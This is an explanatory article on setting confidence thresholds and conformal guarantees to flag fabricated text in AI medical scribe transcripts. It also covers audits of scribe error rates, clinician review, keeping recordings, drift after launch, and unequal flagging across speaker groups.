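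If an error carries a loss of 20 and a check carries a loss of 1, checking is worthwhile when the probability of error is above 1/20, or 5%. Skipping the check gives an expected loss of 1.6 at an error probability of 8%, so the check is worthwhile, but only 0.6 at 3%, so it is not.

The cutoff should vary with the content. If a wrong drug allergy costs 200 and an invented "okay" costs 2, the cutoff is 0.5% for allergies and 50% for "okay". The rule also assumes that reviewers find every error. If they find only half, a check saves half as much and the cutoff doubles to 10%.

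The rule needs calibrated scores. Suppose a detector assigns an error probability of 2% to segments that actually contain errors 8% of the time. A 5% cutoff lets all of them through, although their actual error rate makes them worth checking. This can happen even when the detector is good at ranking segments by how likely they are to contain errors.

If the review budget is fixed, the scores only have to rank the segments well. If staff can listen to 50 of each day's 1,000 segments, they should take the 50 most suspicious, and rescaling the scores would not change which 50 those are. But the clinic can't work out from the ranking alone whether 50 is the right number.

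### Choosing a cutoff on held-out recordings

A developer can also choose the cutoff by counting errors in labelled recordings that were not used to build the detector and plotting a risk-coverage curve. To meet a target risk, the developer finds the highest coverage at which the curve is below the target and uses the score at that point as the cutoff. If a fixed budget determines the coverage instead, the developer reads the corresponding risk from the curve.

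In the earlier example, 14 of 1,000 segments contained fabrications, and the 100 most suspicious segments included 9 of them. If a missed fabrication costs 20 and a check costs 1, checking nothing costs 14 × 20 = 280. Checking those 100 segments costs 100, and the 5 missed fabrications cost 5 × 20 = 100, for a total of 200. Checking everything costs 1,000. Repeating this calculation at every cutoff finds the one with the lowest total cost. This works even with uncalibrated scores, because it uses the labels to count the errors missed at each cutoff.

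The 900 accepted segments contained 5 fabrications, a rate of 0.56%, but because of sampling error the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence. A clinic that needs a rate below 1% therefore can't yet rely on this cutoff. The uncertainty is greater if fabrications cluster in a few bad recordings, because the 900 segments then provide less evidence than 900 independent ones would.

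### Conformal prediction

Conformal methods take this luck into account and provide a guarantee. The standard version, as *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes it, outputs a set of possible answers instead of one. It works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ labelled calibration items and give each a score $s_i$ that is high when the model found the right answer surprising. One minus the probability of the right answer is a common choice.
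2. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cutoff $\hat{q}$. With 99 items and $\alpha$ = 10%, this is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new item, output every answer whose score is at most $\hat{q}$.

The set $C(X)$ then contains the right answer $Y$ with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$:

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

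The guarantee relies on *exchangeability*, which means that the new item could just as well have been one of the calibration items. If so, when its score is ranked with the 99 calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. The guarantee doesn't require the model to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor model produces large sets.

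*Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025) applies this method to identifying a speaker's emotion from speech. Prediction sets suit that task because there are only a few possible emotions. A recording could have countless possible transcripts, and a doctor needs one. A more useful guarantee for transcripts would limit the error rate among the outputs the system accepts.

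### A guarantee for accepted outputs

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, offer a guarantee of this kind for question answering. Their method starts with a list of $K$ candidate thresholds, which the developer fixes before looking at the calibration results. For each threshold $t$, it counts the accepted calibration answers and the wrong ones among them, then calculates an upper confidence bound $B$ on the true error rate. It selects the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target:

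$$\hat{t} = \max\{t : B(t;\, \delta/K) \le \alpha\}$$

If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the method either reports this or chooses a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers at or below $\alpha$. It divides $\delta$ by $K$ because each extra threshold is another chance for one with too high an error rate to qualify by luck.

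Dong and Shinnou tried two bounds. The Hoeffding bound is a simple formula that adds a margin to the observed error rate, and the Clopper-Pearson bound is exact for counts of right and wrong answers. The two differ widely when errors are rare. For 5 fabrications in 900 segments, at 95% confidence and with a single threshold, the Hoeffding bound is 4.6% and the Clopper-Pearson bound is about 1.2%.

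The researchers tested the method with semantic entropy, the score based on how much repeated answers vary in meaning. With the Clopper-Pearson bound, four models answered the numbers of multiple-choice questions shown in the table under different error targets.

| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Answered, 5% target | Answered, 10% target | Answered, 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
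| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 86.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 24% | 17.6% | 62.3% | 90.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 60.8% | 87.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 13.2% | 64.6% |

Vicuna-13B had to decline 87% of the questions to meet the 10% target. Accuracy only partly explains why some models had to decline more questions than others. Qwen2.5-3B made fewer errors than LLaMA-3.1-8B but answered less than half as many questions at the 5% target, probably because semantic entropy was worse at identifying Qwen's most reliable answers.

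If the confidence score were completely uninformative, accepted outputs would have the same error rate at every threshold. The system could not meet a target below the model's overall error rate without withholding everything. It could meet a target above that rate by accepting everything, so the guarantee would hold even though the score was useless. This is a real risk for fabrications because they are rare. If 1.4% of segments contain one, as in Koenecke and colleagues' interviews, a recognizer meets a 5% target without any detector.

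A useful target might be fabrications in at most 0.5% of accepted segments. To certify this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 600 labelled accepted segments with a single threshold, or about 1,200 with 20 candidate thresholds, even if none of those segments contains a fabrication.

The guarantee also has two weaknesses in practice. First, Dong and Shinnou tried every calibration score as a threshold in their experiments but used $\delta$ instead of $\delta/K$. They argue that this is acceptable because the error rate changes fairly steadily with the threshold, but their proof doesn't cover it. Second, the guarantee is satisfied even when the method finds no threshold. At the 5% target, the method found one for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of 100 random splits of the data, and in those 14 an average of 5.5% of the accepted answers were wrong. A developer should therefore be wary of a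 threshold that only just qualifies.

### What to do with flagged text

If a patient answers "Are you allergic to anything?" and the recognizer assigns the answer a low confidence score, the scribe could respond in several ways.

| Response | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the word, as in "cetirizine [?]" | misheard words | an invented sentence stays in the text |
| Leave a gap, as in "[unclear, 04:12–04:15]" | audio with little or no clear speech | correct words may be lost |
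| Ask the speaker to repeat | live conversations | interrupts, and is impossible afterwards |
| Run a second recognizer | recordings, and long invented passages | both may invent the same short phrase |
| Send the audio to a person | drugs, doses and allergies | slow and expensive, and requires the recording |

A system can combine these options. A second recognizer takes little enough computation to run on every flagged segment. If the two recognizers disagree about a drug or an allergy, the scribe can ask the doctor on screen before the patient leaves, much as older telephone systems asked callers to confirm a doubtful result. The scribe leaves a time-stamped gap for anything still unresolved, so a reviewer can find the right few seconds of audio.

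A gap in the transcript helps only if the program that writes the note preserves it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial scribes and found that they filled in missing information. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and one scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In another, the patient's name was inaudible, and the note gave it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. The audit examined finished notes, so it can't show whether the recognizer or the language model that wrote the note invented these details.

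### How often AI-written notes are wrong

Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the three scribes, which produced 565 notes. Language models proposed possible errors, and models from different companies tried to refute each one in two further checks. At least one error survived these checks in 31.3% of the notes. Some notes of telephone calls even described a physical examination. Access to patient records, which the scribes lacked, might have prevented invented identities and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the rate to 24.8%.

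Such figures depend heavily on how strictly errors are judged. On a sample of the same candidate errors, the reviewing model confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Doctors checked small samples of the confirmed errors and agreed with 32 of 33.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated 356 draft notes from their own clinic visits. They found fabrications in 11.5% and omissions in 18%, and judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) reports tests of 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for purchase. Nine fabricated information and twelve recorded the wrong drug. Accuracy had counted for only 4% of the score used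 to approve them, and they did not have to reach a minimum accuracy score.

Fabrication rates look much lower per sentence than per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences that found fabrications in 1.47%. If fabrications occurred independently at that rate, 31% of 25-sentence notes would contain at least one.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

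Health systems rely on clinicians to correct these drafts. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, and Fox and colleagues note that this classification depends on the review. Ontario's guidelines tell doctors to check the notes, but the scribes did not require them to confirm that they had.

Review catches some errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false statement, but the sixth, who was the least experienced, left it in.

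Other results are worse. In an experiment with AI-drafted replies to patients, summarized by the medical reference service Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with errors in the drafts. Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* describes them as most of the physicians. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% of scribe users said they corrected nearly all the generated documents, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

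Physicians in Taylor and colleagues' pilot left 14.9% of 960 drafts completely unedited. This doesn't show whether they read those drafts carefully, or at all, since many drafts may have needed no changes. Reviewers had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated.

Reviewers may also trust a system too much once it has proved reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. Checking a note is a different task from reading a mammogram, but doctors who sign notes also see many correct drafts before a wrong one.

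Confidence flags could help reviewers focus on a few doubtful passages, but they could also make reviewers less careful with everything else. None of these studies tested whether the flags help doctors find errors in notes.

### Keeping the audio

A reviewer can check a doubtful passage only by listening to the recording. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, by which time they may not remember whether a patient said 50 or 15 milligrams. The scribe's transcript can't replace the recording, because if the recognizer invented a sentence, the note and the transcript will agree.

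There is little good evidence on how often clinics keep recordings. Clinics have good reasons to delete them, because consultations are sensitive. But if a clinic deletes the audio before anyone reads the draft, nobody can check flagged passages against it, which is the most reliable response to a flag. One compromise would be to keep the whole recording until the doctor signs the note, then keep only the flagged passages and a small random sample for a limited time.

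### Changes after launch

A fixed threshold can stop working over time. A new microphone or a noisier room can lower the scores of correct words, and a new model version can change all the scores. The calibration recordings then no longer resemble new ones, so a conformal guarantee no longer applies.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) show how large the effect can be in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They built a detector that lists the facts in a transcript and checks whether each appears in the note. When they deliberately removed a fact from some notes, the detector found 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Its false-alarm rate rose to 22.4% when they applied the same rule to real notes from the three scribes. A second detector's false-alarm rate rose from 6.2% to 44.2%. After the researchers reset its threshold on real notes, it found 32.2%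 of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models at different temperatures and levels of quantization, which stores a network's weights with less precision to save memory. Changing either setting could shift the scores and invalidate the calibration, even though the questions came from the same source.

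Different changes call for different checks.

| Problem | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| New microphone, room or clinic | track the share of segments flagged at each site | a sudden rise or fall |
| New model version or setting | rerun a fixed set of labelled recordings | different scores or errors on the same audio |
| Missed fabrications | listen to a random sample of unflagged segments | invented text |
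| Unequal rejection | listen to random segments from each group of speakers | correct speech flagged more often in one group |
| Less careful review | compare how much doctors edit with the errors an audit finds | fewer edits but no fewer errors |

The fixed recordings are especially important for customers of hosted services. None of the three scribes in *One note in three* gave its customers a version number, so without the recordings a clinic might not know that the model had changed. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian research group, similarly argues that one test before purchase isn't enough because accuracy and bias can change over time. It was discussing Ontario's tests, which covered tools in use up to summer 2025.

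A clinic also has to audit unflagged output, because reviewers who see only flagged segments won't see the fabrications the detector missed. The audit sample must be fairly large. If 0.5% of unflagged segments contain a fabrication, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none. Finding none in 300 shows only that the true rate is probably below 1%.

Some researchers try to adapt the threshold as the inputs change. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested hallucination detection on changing mixes of questions. Standard conformal thresholds came close to the target recall on average, but their results varied more than those of an adaptive method. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) compared abstention methods on streams of 30,000 questions whose source changes over time. A system that adapts during use needs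 feedback on which of its outputs were wrong, and in a clinic this again requires someone to listen to the audio.

### Speakers the system rejects more often

An average can hide poor service for a small group. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags 3% of correct segments from most patients but 15% from patients with a particular accent, who make up 5% of the total. The overall false-alarm rate is 3.6%, which looks acceptable, but patients with the accent get five times as many gaps in their notes or requests to repeat themselves. Conformal guarantees have the same limitation. A 5% error rate among accepted segments could mean 3% for 90% of the speech and 23% for the rest.

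Comparing the share of segments flagged in each group is a useful first check, but it doesn't show whether the threshold is unfair. Whisper fabricated text more often for speakers with aphasia, so a good detector should flag their transcripts more often too. The fair comparison is how often correct segments are flagged in each group, and someone has to listen to the segments to know which are correct. Ontario did not require vendors to provide such evidence. It asked them only to describe how they control bias, and its accuracy tests used the same two simulated recordings for every vendor. The purchasing agency has since agreed to require bias test results.

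A clinic that finds a gap could set a separate threshold for the affected group. This would reduce false alarms but let more of that group's fabrications through. Reducing both kinds of error requires a score that better separates correct transcripts from fabrications for those speakers, and developing one needs labelled recordings of them.
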